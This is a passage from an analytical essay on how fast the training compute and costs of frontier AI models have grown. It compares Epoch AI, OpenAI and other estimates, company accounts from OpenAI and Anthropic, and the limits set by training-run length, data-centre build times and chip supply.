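Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Growth may have slowed after 2017. Or, from late 2015, a few rich companies may have begun to train models 10 to 100 times larger than anyone else's, and OpenAI fitted one trend to both groups, so the jump between them looked like fast growth. The researchers prefer the second explanation because compute for the ordinary models grew at about the same rate before and after 2016. Compute for the 16 large-scale models grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months, but they warn that this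 may be noise because there are so few models. They are also not confident that the two groups are distinct.

Two years later, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, using 333 compute estimates against 98 in the earlier study. It fitted several kinds of curve to the ten largest models at each date and found strong evidence that their growth had slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. That calculation excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Including them raises the starting level and lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to researchers in the early 2010s using far less compute than they could easily have had, which let them scale up quickly until runs of around 10^22 FLOP began to need large dedicated clusters.

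Epoch AI also tested whether such rates would have predicted later models, starting from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. At four times a year, the largest run in March 2023 would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and at five times a year 3 × 10^25. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10^25. For Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the same two rates give 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, and the estimate is 5 × 10^25. The test is somewhat easier to pass than it looks, because Epoch AI partly derived the rates from these models. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have had to choose between 3.2 times a year, the rate for notable models, and 6.9, the rate for the largest ones.

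Epoch AI's most recent figures are close to these. Its headline growth rate for notable models since 2010 is 4.4 times a year, though the line fitted through 428 models on the same page has a slope of 4.7. Both are within the margin of error of 4.3 to 5.2. For frontier language models, the rate since 2020 is 5 times a year (with a margin of 4 to 6), which compounds to the increase of about 10,000-fold that Epoch AI reports.

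Other publications mostly repeat this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, gives growth of about 5 times a year, but its source is Epoch AI, so it adds no independent support. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through just 12 models from AlexNet to 2026 and gets 3.5 times a year. The first and last points alone would give about 4.7, so the lower rate comes from the choice of models in between.

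### Why the rate depends on the list

| Measured by | Which models | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 large, well-known systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 milestone systems | 2012–2017 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
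| Epoch AI | Top ten at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Top ten at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 12 chosen models | 2012–2026 | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Epoch AI | 428 notable models | Since 2010 | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI | Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

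A list of notable models includes models with very different training budgets. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 two days after Grok 4 came out. Both are on Epoch AI's list, although Grok 4 used about 170 times as much compute. The growth rate for such a list reflects spending across the whole field, including universities. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify if it has more than 5,000 citations, or if its training cost over $1 million or at least 1% as much as that of the most expensive model to date. Researchers use the list to measure how large models are, even though the cost rule admits some models because they are large.

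Epoch AI's *Overview* of its database defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released, while its current trend figure uses the top five. The cutoff makes little difference to the estimated growth rate. In 2024, Epoch AI found that compute grew by a factor of 5.2 to 5.4 a year for every cutoff from the top five to the top twenty. Changing the kind of definition matters much more. In 2022, Epoch AI called a model large-scale if its compute was well above the average for its time, and applying that definition to the newer data gives a factor of 3.7 a year instead of 5.3.

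The growth rate of the largest model's training compute depends heavily on single projects. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, that compute rose about 1,600-fold, or 4.2 times a year. Over the same five years, the training compute of the third-largest language model on Epoch AI's list rose more than 6,000-fold, because GPT-3 was far ahead of nearly every other model in 2020. A growth rate based on the five largest models includes this catching up, which a rate based only on the largest model misses.

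The same effect is larger for language models as a group. Their training compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from 2017 because they started small, when image and game-playing models used the most compute. They reached the frontier around 2020, and the largest have since grown at about the same pace as the frontier overall.

The frontier rate is the relevant one for the argument about capital, because a laboratory that wants to lead has to match the leaders. The rate for notable models would slightly understate how fast its compute must grow. The rate for all language models would badly overstate it, as would OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, which was still the published figure when OpenAI went to investors in 2019.

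### How firm the trend is now

AI laboratories publish much less about their models than they did in 2018. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable new models from 2023, only 44 of which had known training compute. For the rest, and often for the largest models, researchers estimate compute from the hardware, the length of the training run or other clues. Epoch AI labels its estimates "Confident" if it expects them to be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30.

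Errors like these partly cancel out when a trend is based on many models, but only three models on Epoch AI's list are above 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI (Grok 3 and Grok 4) and one from OpenAI (GPT-4.5). If the end point of a five-year trend were wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, a true growth rate of 5 times a year could look like anything from 3.2 to 7.9 times a year.

Each whole-numbered generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, until GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released that August, very likely used less. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model, and Epoch AI gives none for GPT-5.

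The explanation is a change in how laboratories train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. In post-training, the developers train it further on narrower material, such as problems whose answers they can check. Until 2024, most laboratories used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason step by step. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods worked so well that a laboratory could cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, applied the new methods to a smaller model because testing them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and chips than it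 had.

Although the final run for GPT-5 was probably smaller, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which covers experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A laboratory's need for money can therefore keep growing even when the compute used in its final runs does not, and the argument for raising capital depends on that need.

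The largest models are often not the best ones. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At 5 times a year, the largest runs would have grown more than 50-fold over that period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was among the best of early 2025, used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.6 times as much as GPT-4. Anyone who uses the 5-fold rate to describe growth in the compute needed for a leading model is assuming that the largest models are also the best.

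Post-training also makes it harder to define a single training run. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. It lists their compute separately, at an estimated 3.4 and 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the extra training apparently added a little under a fifth. That share may grow, since Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from a hundredth of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. Much of this compute is used to run the model so that it can attempt problems and learn from the results, much as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. Whether to count the compute used for these attempts once mattered for only one unusual program, but it now affects most leading models. Epoch AI also raises a harder case, in which a large model writes the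 training data for a small one. Researchers have not agreed on whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

There is very little data on the models of 2026. The latest entry on Epoch AI's list is from September 2025, and Grok 4 was still the largest known run on it a year later, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If runs had kept growing fivefold each year since Grok 4, the largest would now be around 5 × 10^27. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes about 3 × 10^26 for 2026, which is less than Grok 4 used. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Some outside guesses for the largest 2026 models are already above 10^27, but they depend on assumptions about chips and budgets that no laboratory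 has confirmed.

Spending gives some indirect evidence of growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute has been growing about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. A dollar spent on AI chips also buys roughly 50% more computing each year. If the companies get the full benefit, total compute is growing about 6-fold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI, in line with the 5-fold trend. But the money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth has gone into the largest runs.

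## How fast does the cost grow?

A laboratory raises dollars, while the trend in training compute counts operations, so anyone who wants to use the trend to argue for capital has to convert one into the other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, do this in one line:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × share of that speed reached × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

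Dividing a training run's total compute by the speed a chip actually reaches gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying those by the hourly price gives the cost. Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 420 million chip-hours on H100s running at a third of their rated speed. Denain and Wu assume that such a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the run would cost about $600 million to $1.3 billion. If the chips reached only a sixth of their rated speed, the cost would double.

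### What a dollar buys

If chips reach about the same share of their rated speed from year to year, the growth in training costs is roughly the growth in compute divided by the growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI's current figures give 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4 times a year. This is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5 for the growth of training costs, but the two probably rely on the same compute estimates, so they are not independent. Costs double every 6.9 months at the first rate and every 6.6 months at the second. Compute doubles every 5.2 months, so cheaper chips lengthen the doubling time by less than two months.

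To get the 1.49, Epoch AI divided the total rated performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.36 to 1.66. Comparing individual chips gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is also a gain of about 50% a year over the nine years.

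Performance per dollar improves unevenly, however. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A laboratory that wanted to raise its compute fivefold every year would have had to multiply its spending by 4.7 a year in the first period and by 2.5 in the second. A laboratory that has to raise money while performance per dollar is barely improving therefore needs considerably more than the average growth of 3.4 times a year suggests. Epoch AI's margins of error also leave a wide range. With the slowest compute growth it considers plausible (4 times a year) and the fastest gains in performance per dollar, costs grow 2.4 times a year. With the fastest compute growth (6 times) and the slowest gains, they grow 4.4 times.

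Two laboratories could also pay quite different amounts to train identical models. Epoch AI estimates that Google gets about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from one of its own chips, the TPU v6e, as a buyer gets from Nvidia's GB300. Google pays its manufacturing partners, while most of its rivals pay Nvidia's price, which includes a large profit margin. Epoch AI warns that the comparison favors Google, because an outside buyer would pay more for the TPU.

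### Buying, renting and charging by the run

The cost of training the same model can differ by a factor of up to twenty, depending on what is counted. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the final training run cost $40 million.

Both numbers can be right because the owner can reuse the chips for the next model. The chips are worth less by then, since better ones have come out. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, in line with the historical improvement in price-performance. They amortise the hardware, which means they count the value the chips lose during a run as part of its cost, along with electricity.

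Suppose a laboratory owns a cluster worth $1 billion when training begins. By Cottier and colleagues' formula, a 100-day run uses up about $88 million of that value. A 200-day run on the same cluster uses up about $177 million and, at the same speed, performs twice as many operations. The longer run costs more even though the laboratory buys no extra chips, because the chips lose value for another 100 days and can't be used for anything else during that time. If the laboratory rents the chips instead, the cost also doubles, because it pays for twice as many chip-hours.

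The cost of a training run can grow faster than spending on hardware because runs are getting longer. Training time for large models has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2018. If that continues, a laboratory whose training costs grow by a factor of 3.4 a year needs to increase its spending on chips by a factor of only about 2.2 a year. Once its runs reach the practical limit of about nine months, its spending on chips has to grow as fast as its training costs.

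A laboratory that argues for raising capital should therefore say which cost it means. The purchase price better measures the money needed before training starts, and Cottier and colleagues recommend it for judging barriers to entry and financial risk. The amortised cost is a better guide to whether a model will pay for itself. Most laboratories avoid the purchase price by renting. OpenAI, for example, owned hardly any chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and rented from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. The owner pays these costs and recovers them from its tenants in instalments, along with a profit.

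### The 2024 estimate of training costs

Cottier and colleagues made the most detailed public estimate of how training costs have grown. They took 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For each model, they looked up the price of the chips and added the cost of the servers and network. The server adds about 64% to the price of a chip, and the network connecting the servers adds another 23%. An Nvidia A100 that sold for $15,000 in 2020 comes to about $31,000 as part of a cluster.

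Google's chips were harder to price because Google had never sold them. Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the price of comparable Nvidia chips, then took the geometric mean, about $5,000 per chip. For the latest type in the study, the estimates were $2,200 and $12,100.

On average, the AI chips made up 44% of a training run's amortised cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%. A 10% fall in chip prices alone would therefore cut the total cost by only about 4%.

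The total grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine and a half months. When Cottier and colleagues repeated the calculation with cloud rental prices, costs grew 2.5 times a year. Individual models were about twice as expensive by this measure, because cloud prices include the provider's profit, and developers of leading models usually own their chips or have private deals.

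The growth rate is more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that their amortised figures are accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on graphics chips and a factor of five for those trained on Google's chips. They could compare their estimates with known costs for only two models. Meta's OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the project's grant and electricity use imply a cost of about $1.2 million, while the two methods gave $2 million and $0.8 million. The amortised method was too low both times, but this would have little effect on the growth rate if it were too low by the same factor every year.

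### Why 2.4 and 3.5 differ

A laboratory's plans depend heavily on whether it expects costs to grow 2.4 or 3.5 times a year. If its largest run costs $500 million today, its largest run in three years would cost $6.9 billion at the first rate and $21 billion at the second.

The two rates differ partly because they cover different periods. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, attributes both to Epoch AI and dates the lower one from 2016 and the higher one from 2020. Epoch AI's list of model costs, in 2023 dollars, fits this. Google's 2016 translation model cost about $200,000, GPT-3 in 2020 about $2 million, GPT-4 in 2023 about $40 million and Grok 4 in 2025 about $500 million. Costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year between the first two models, 2.9 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about 3.0 between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

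But this speed-up partly reflects the choice of models. The most expensive model on Epoch AI's list before GPT-3 is OpenAI Five, the full version of the Dota 2 program, at $4 million in December 2019. Measured from OpenAI Five instead of GPT-3, costs grew 2.4 times a year to Grok 4, the same as the long-run rate.

Google's cheap chips also lowered the 2024 estimate. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate chip costs for nearly half of the models from Google's production costs, and when they left those models out, they found growth of about 3 times a year. They put the cost of Gemini Ultra at $30 million and GPT-4 at $40 million, although Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute. Including Google's models makes costs appear to rise more slowly than they do for a laboratory that has to buy from Nvidia, which is the relevant case for most companies seeking investment. The 3.5 figure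 also appears beside a compute trend for the top five language models, whereas the 2.4 figure covers the top ten models of any kind.

Grok 4 gives a small test of the rates, because it came out more than a year after Cottier and colleagues published theirs. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4 times a year gives about $300 million by July 2025, and 3.5 times gives about $730 million. The rate that excludes Google's chips, 3 times a year, gives $510 million, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is $500 million. One model can't establish the rate, especially when its estimated cost could be off by a factor of three, but about 3 times a year seems a reasonable guess for final runs on bought chips.

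Leaders of AI labs have expected faster growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in April 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. No model on Epoch AI's cost list had reached that by mid-2025. Amodei may have been using the cost of renting hardware, by which Grok 4 comes fairly close, or including more than the final run. He also had a company to finance, and a forecast of very high costs can easily be used as an argument for investing in it.

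### The final run is the smaller part

These estimates cover only the final training run, and laboratories spend much more than that to develop a model. For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. They had little evidence on how developers divided their compute. The smaller versions of GPT-3 used at least 14% as much compute as the main run, smaller models took about 63% of BLOOM's total, and the developers of OPT-175B put their full cost at about twice that of the largest run. From this, Cottier and colleagues judged that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, and most likely about 2.2 times. Including the extra compute raised their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost from $40 million to $90 million.

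Staff made up 29% to 49% of total development costs, hardware 47% to 64% and electricity 2% to 6%. Excluding equity, which is a large part of pay at AI companies, the staff portion fell to between 19% and 33%. Salaries are not part of the compute argument, but they add to the money a laboratory needs. A nonprofit can't offer equity, so it would have to pay the full amount in cash or hire people who accept less.

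The factor of 2.2 proved much too low for estimating a laboratory's overall budget. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 compute spending using press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference (running the models for users) and $1 billion on research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. That brought the total to about $5 billion for research and training and about $2 billion for inference.

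It then estimated what the final training runs of the released models had cost. The most expensive by far was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, or between $130 million and $1.2 billion. It put the total for all the released models, including GPT-4o, the early reasoning models and the video generator Sora Turbo, at roughly $500 million, about a tenth of the $5 billion. The other 90% went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

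The breakdown is uncertain because the documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter, and because the two-year assumption is a guess. If OpenAI had spent only $1 billion on research compute that year, the final runs would be 12% of the total instead of 10%. Even at the top of its range, GPT-4.5 would account for about a quarter. The conclusion that final runs were a minority is therefore much more certain than their exact share.

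Denain and Wu later found the same pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can see what has worked for others. That would explain MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to test the idea.

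Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing one model, while the later studies count everything a laboratory spends on research in a period, including ideas that lead nowhere. Investors have to fund all of that research, so the growth of the largest training runs is only an indirect guide to how fast a laboratory's budget must grow. The two rates match if final runs keep a constant share of research spending, but nobody outside the laboratories has data on that share for more than about a year at any one company.

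### What the accounts show

Company accounts avoid these problems, since they record what a laboratory spent. OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to financial documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and TechSpot described. That is about a 2.5-fold increase, or a doubling every 9.3 months. The cost of serving customers (cost of revenue) rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, a doubling every 8 months.

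Research and development spending includes salaries as well as chips. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of the 2025 total to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. That is more than the $9 billion Epoch AI had estimated for all of OpenAI's research compute that year. If the payment was mostly for computing and the $5 billion estimate for 2024 is about right, OpenAI's research compute spending doubled in roughly 11 months, or somewhat faster if it also paid other suppliers.

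Anthropic's spending has grown faster. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Epoch AI had estimated $6.8 billion from press reports, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, so such estimates can be fairly accurate. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, which is a doubling every 6.2 months.

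Tom's Hardware estimated how Anthropic's compute costs were divided in both half-years from the cost categories in its accounts, because Anthropic runs all its computing as one pool and does not publish the split. The cost of serving customers rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion, but its share of all compute fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. The cost of training, research and the company's internal use of its own models rose nearly fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion.

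| What grew | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of a run, from compute and price-performance | Current rates | 3.4 times | 6.9 months |
| Cost of a run, Cottier and colleagues | 2016–2023 | 2.4 times | 9.5 months |
| OpenAI, research and development | 2024 to 2025 | 2.5 times | 9.3 months |
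| OpenAI, serving customers | 2024 to 2025 | 2.8 times | 8.0 months |
| Anthropic, all compute | 2024 to 2025 | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic, all compute | First half 2025 to first half 2026 | 3.8 times | 6.2 months |
| Anthropic, research, training and internal use | First half 2025 to first half 2026 | 4.9 times | 5.2 months |
| Anthropic, serving customers | First half 2025 to first half 2026 | 2.3 times | 9.8 months |

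Every rate in the table is far above the growth in compute per dollar, which doubles every 1.7 years. The premise that cheaper chips cannot offset the growth in compute therefore holds on any of these measures. How quickly spending grows is much less certain, and the rates for the two companies differ by more than the various estimates for training costs do.

Anthropic's research spending doubled as fast as training compute has, but this is partly a coincidence, since spending is measured in dollars and training compute in operations. With the usual gain in price-performance, Anthropic's research compute would have grown more than sevenfold in the year. Some of the spending went to running Claude for the company's own engineers, which is not research in the ordinary sense and takes compute much as serving customers does. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code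 in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic also had more demand from customers than it could serve, so it gave up sales by choosing to use most of its chips for research and internal work.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs kept accelerating in the third quarter of 2026. They reached $9.9 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year and 382% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). At that rate, costs double about every 5.3 months.

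Much of the increase came from price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Epoch AI's price-performance figure tracks what buyers pay for chips, and a laboratory that has to rent at short notice may get little of that improvement. Anthropic is building its own dedicated capacity, which should replace the short-term rentals with cheaper long-term supply, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In the near term the company expects to use more short-term compute, so its bill could keep growing faster than the amount of computing it gets.

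## How long can the growth continue?

In 2018, OpenAI expected that the 3.4-month doubling in training compute could continue for several more years, because the largest runs used only a few million dollars' worth of hardware and the world spent $1 trillion a year on it. "Absolute limits remain far away," it wrote. But going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes only about 17.6 doublings, or five years at 3.4 months each. If costs had risen as fast as compute, a single training run would have cost as much as the world's annual hardware spending by mid-2023. Cheaper chips would have delayed that by about a year.

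### Forecasts of the end

In a July 2018 guest post for AI Impacts, *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey asked how long anyone could afford the growth in training compute. He put the computing cost of AlphaGo Zero, including experiments, at about $10 million. After allowing for cheaper chips, he found that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. The cost would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. For the US government, he assumed a limit of 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The cost would reach that limit in five to six years.

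Greg Brockman had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years, using only proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction. When the five years ended in mid-2023, the largest known run was GPT-4, which used several thousand times less compute than the trend required.

Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, another guest post for AI Impacts, drew a gloomier conclusion from OpenAI's data. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit had contributed less to progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. In drug development, spending has risen exponentially while the rate of new drugs has stayed steady, and people in that field treat this as bad news. Garfinkel therefore expected AI progress to slow fairly soon, barring major changes.

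He was right that the growth was hard to sustain, but progress has not slowed. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Learning to train models to reason was probably the kind of change he had made an exception for.

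By 2022 growth was visibly falling behind the trend. In *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that on OpenAI's trend the cost of one leading model would pass US GDP in June 2026, or in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years. Both dates have passed, and the most expensive run on Epoch AI's cost list, Grok 4, cost about $500 million.

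Lohn and Musser did not expect the trend to get that far. They pointed out that GPT-3 had already fallen below the trend line, and predicted that growth would slow rather than stop as laboratories relied more on efficiency and less on size. Growth did slow, to about five times a year, but the compute used in the largest training runs still grew more than a thousandfold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

The 3.4-month trend ended in a way none of these forecasters described. Growth slowed while the largest runs still cost a few million dollars, long before any company reached a ceiling. The ceilings have also risen. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than twice what Carey thought a private company could put into one experiment, although that budget also covers the rest of its research and serving its users. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1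 trillion, which was OpenAI's 2018 figure for all hardware spending worldwide.

At the slower rate of 3.4 times a year, costs would take ten years instead of five to grow from $5 million to $1 trillion, reaching that level in 2028. Actual hardware costs have risen almost that fast. In mid-2026 the largest known data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, had cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is 7,000 times $5 million, or about a threefold increase each year. This somewhat overstates the growth, because the $35 billion includes buildings and the site does more than train one model.

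### How long a run can last

Training runs are approaching about nine months, the length beyond which extending them is no longer worthwhile. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this limit exists.

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount to spend on chips and wants to finish a model by a certain date. An early start gives the chips longer to work, and a late one gives the laboratory better chips and methods for the same money. Let g be the continuous yearly rate at which chips and methods improve. A run of L years that ends on the chosen date then achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

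L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. If only chips improve, at the rate of 0.28 that Sevilla and colleagues used, the best length is about 3.6 years. Better training methods shorten it a great deal. Epoch AI now estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Allowing for the uncertainty in these rates, it could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. At the current pace, training time reaches the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

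The limit is soft. By the same formula, a year-long run achieves only 6% less than the best possible run, while an 18-month run achieves 30% less.

Laboratories also do not seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, compared the model with 95 past runs. The average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date. A company that buys chips can also keep using them after the run, so it has less reason to wait than the formula assumes. But the longest run in the data lasted six months, which is consistent with the limit itself. An Epoch AI researcher who later commented on the study thought that developers mostly weigh the gain from more training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year.

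Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Once runs stop getting longer, a laboratory that had been increasing its training compute fivefold a year would increase it only about 3.6-fold a year from other sources. The laboratory could make up the difference by buying more chips or by spreading one run over several data centres, so growth could continue at a higher cost.

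### How long a data centre takes

The top AI supercomputers of 2025 had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Nobody can rent a system that large at a few days' notice. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long a laboratory has to wait for compute at each level of spending.

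| Spending on compute | What it requires | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

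Epoch AI reasoned that investors will not invest a trillion dollars at once. They will pay for one step, see what the resulting model earns, and decide about the next. If each step takes longer, growth slows. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035.

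The slowdown has not shown up so far. OpenAI plans to spend about three times as much in 2026 as it did in 2025. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which has about as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. Builders can sometimes finish much faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed the first Colossus in 122 days.

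The near future is partly predictable because large data centres take about two years to build, and those opening in early 2028 are already under construction. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by then. Hyperion would imply a doubling time closer to 11 months, unless a larger site opens first. This is only mild evidence of a slowdown, because a laboratory can use several sites and because Epoch AI previously expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, so its forecast could change again.

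A laboratory can grow as fast as it likes despite long building times if it orders data centres far enough ahead, but it has to commit the money earlier. If its spending grows 3.4-fold a year and a data centre takes 2.1 years to build, the one it orders today has to fit a budget about 13 times as large as today's. If growth then disappoints, the laboratory and its backers are left with more capacity than its customers and experiments need.

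### How many chips there are

Chip supply can limit growth even for a laboratory with enough money and good planning. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. Three companies make most of the fast memory in them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines that print the circuits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers expands.

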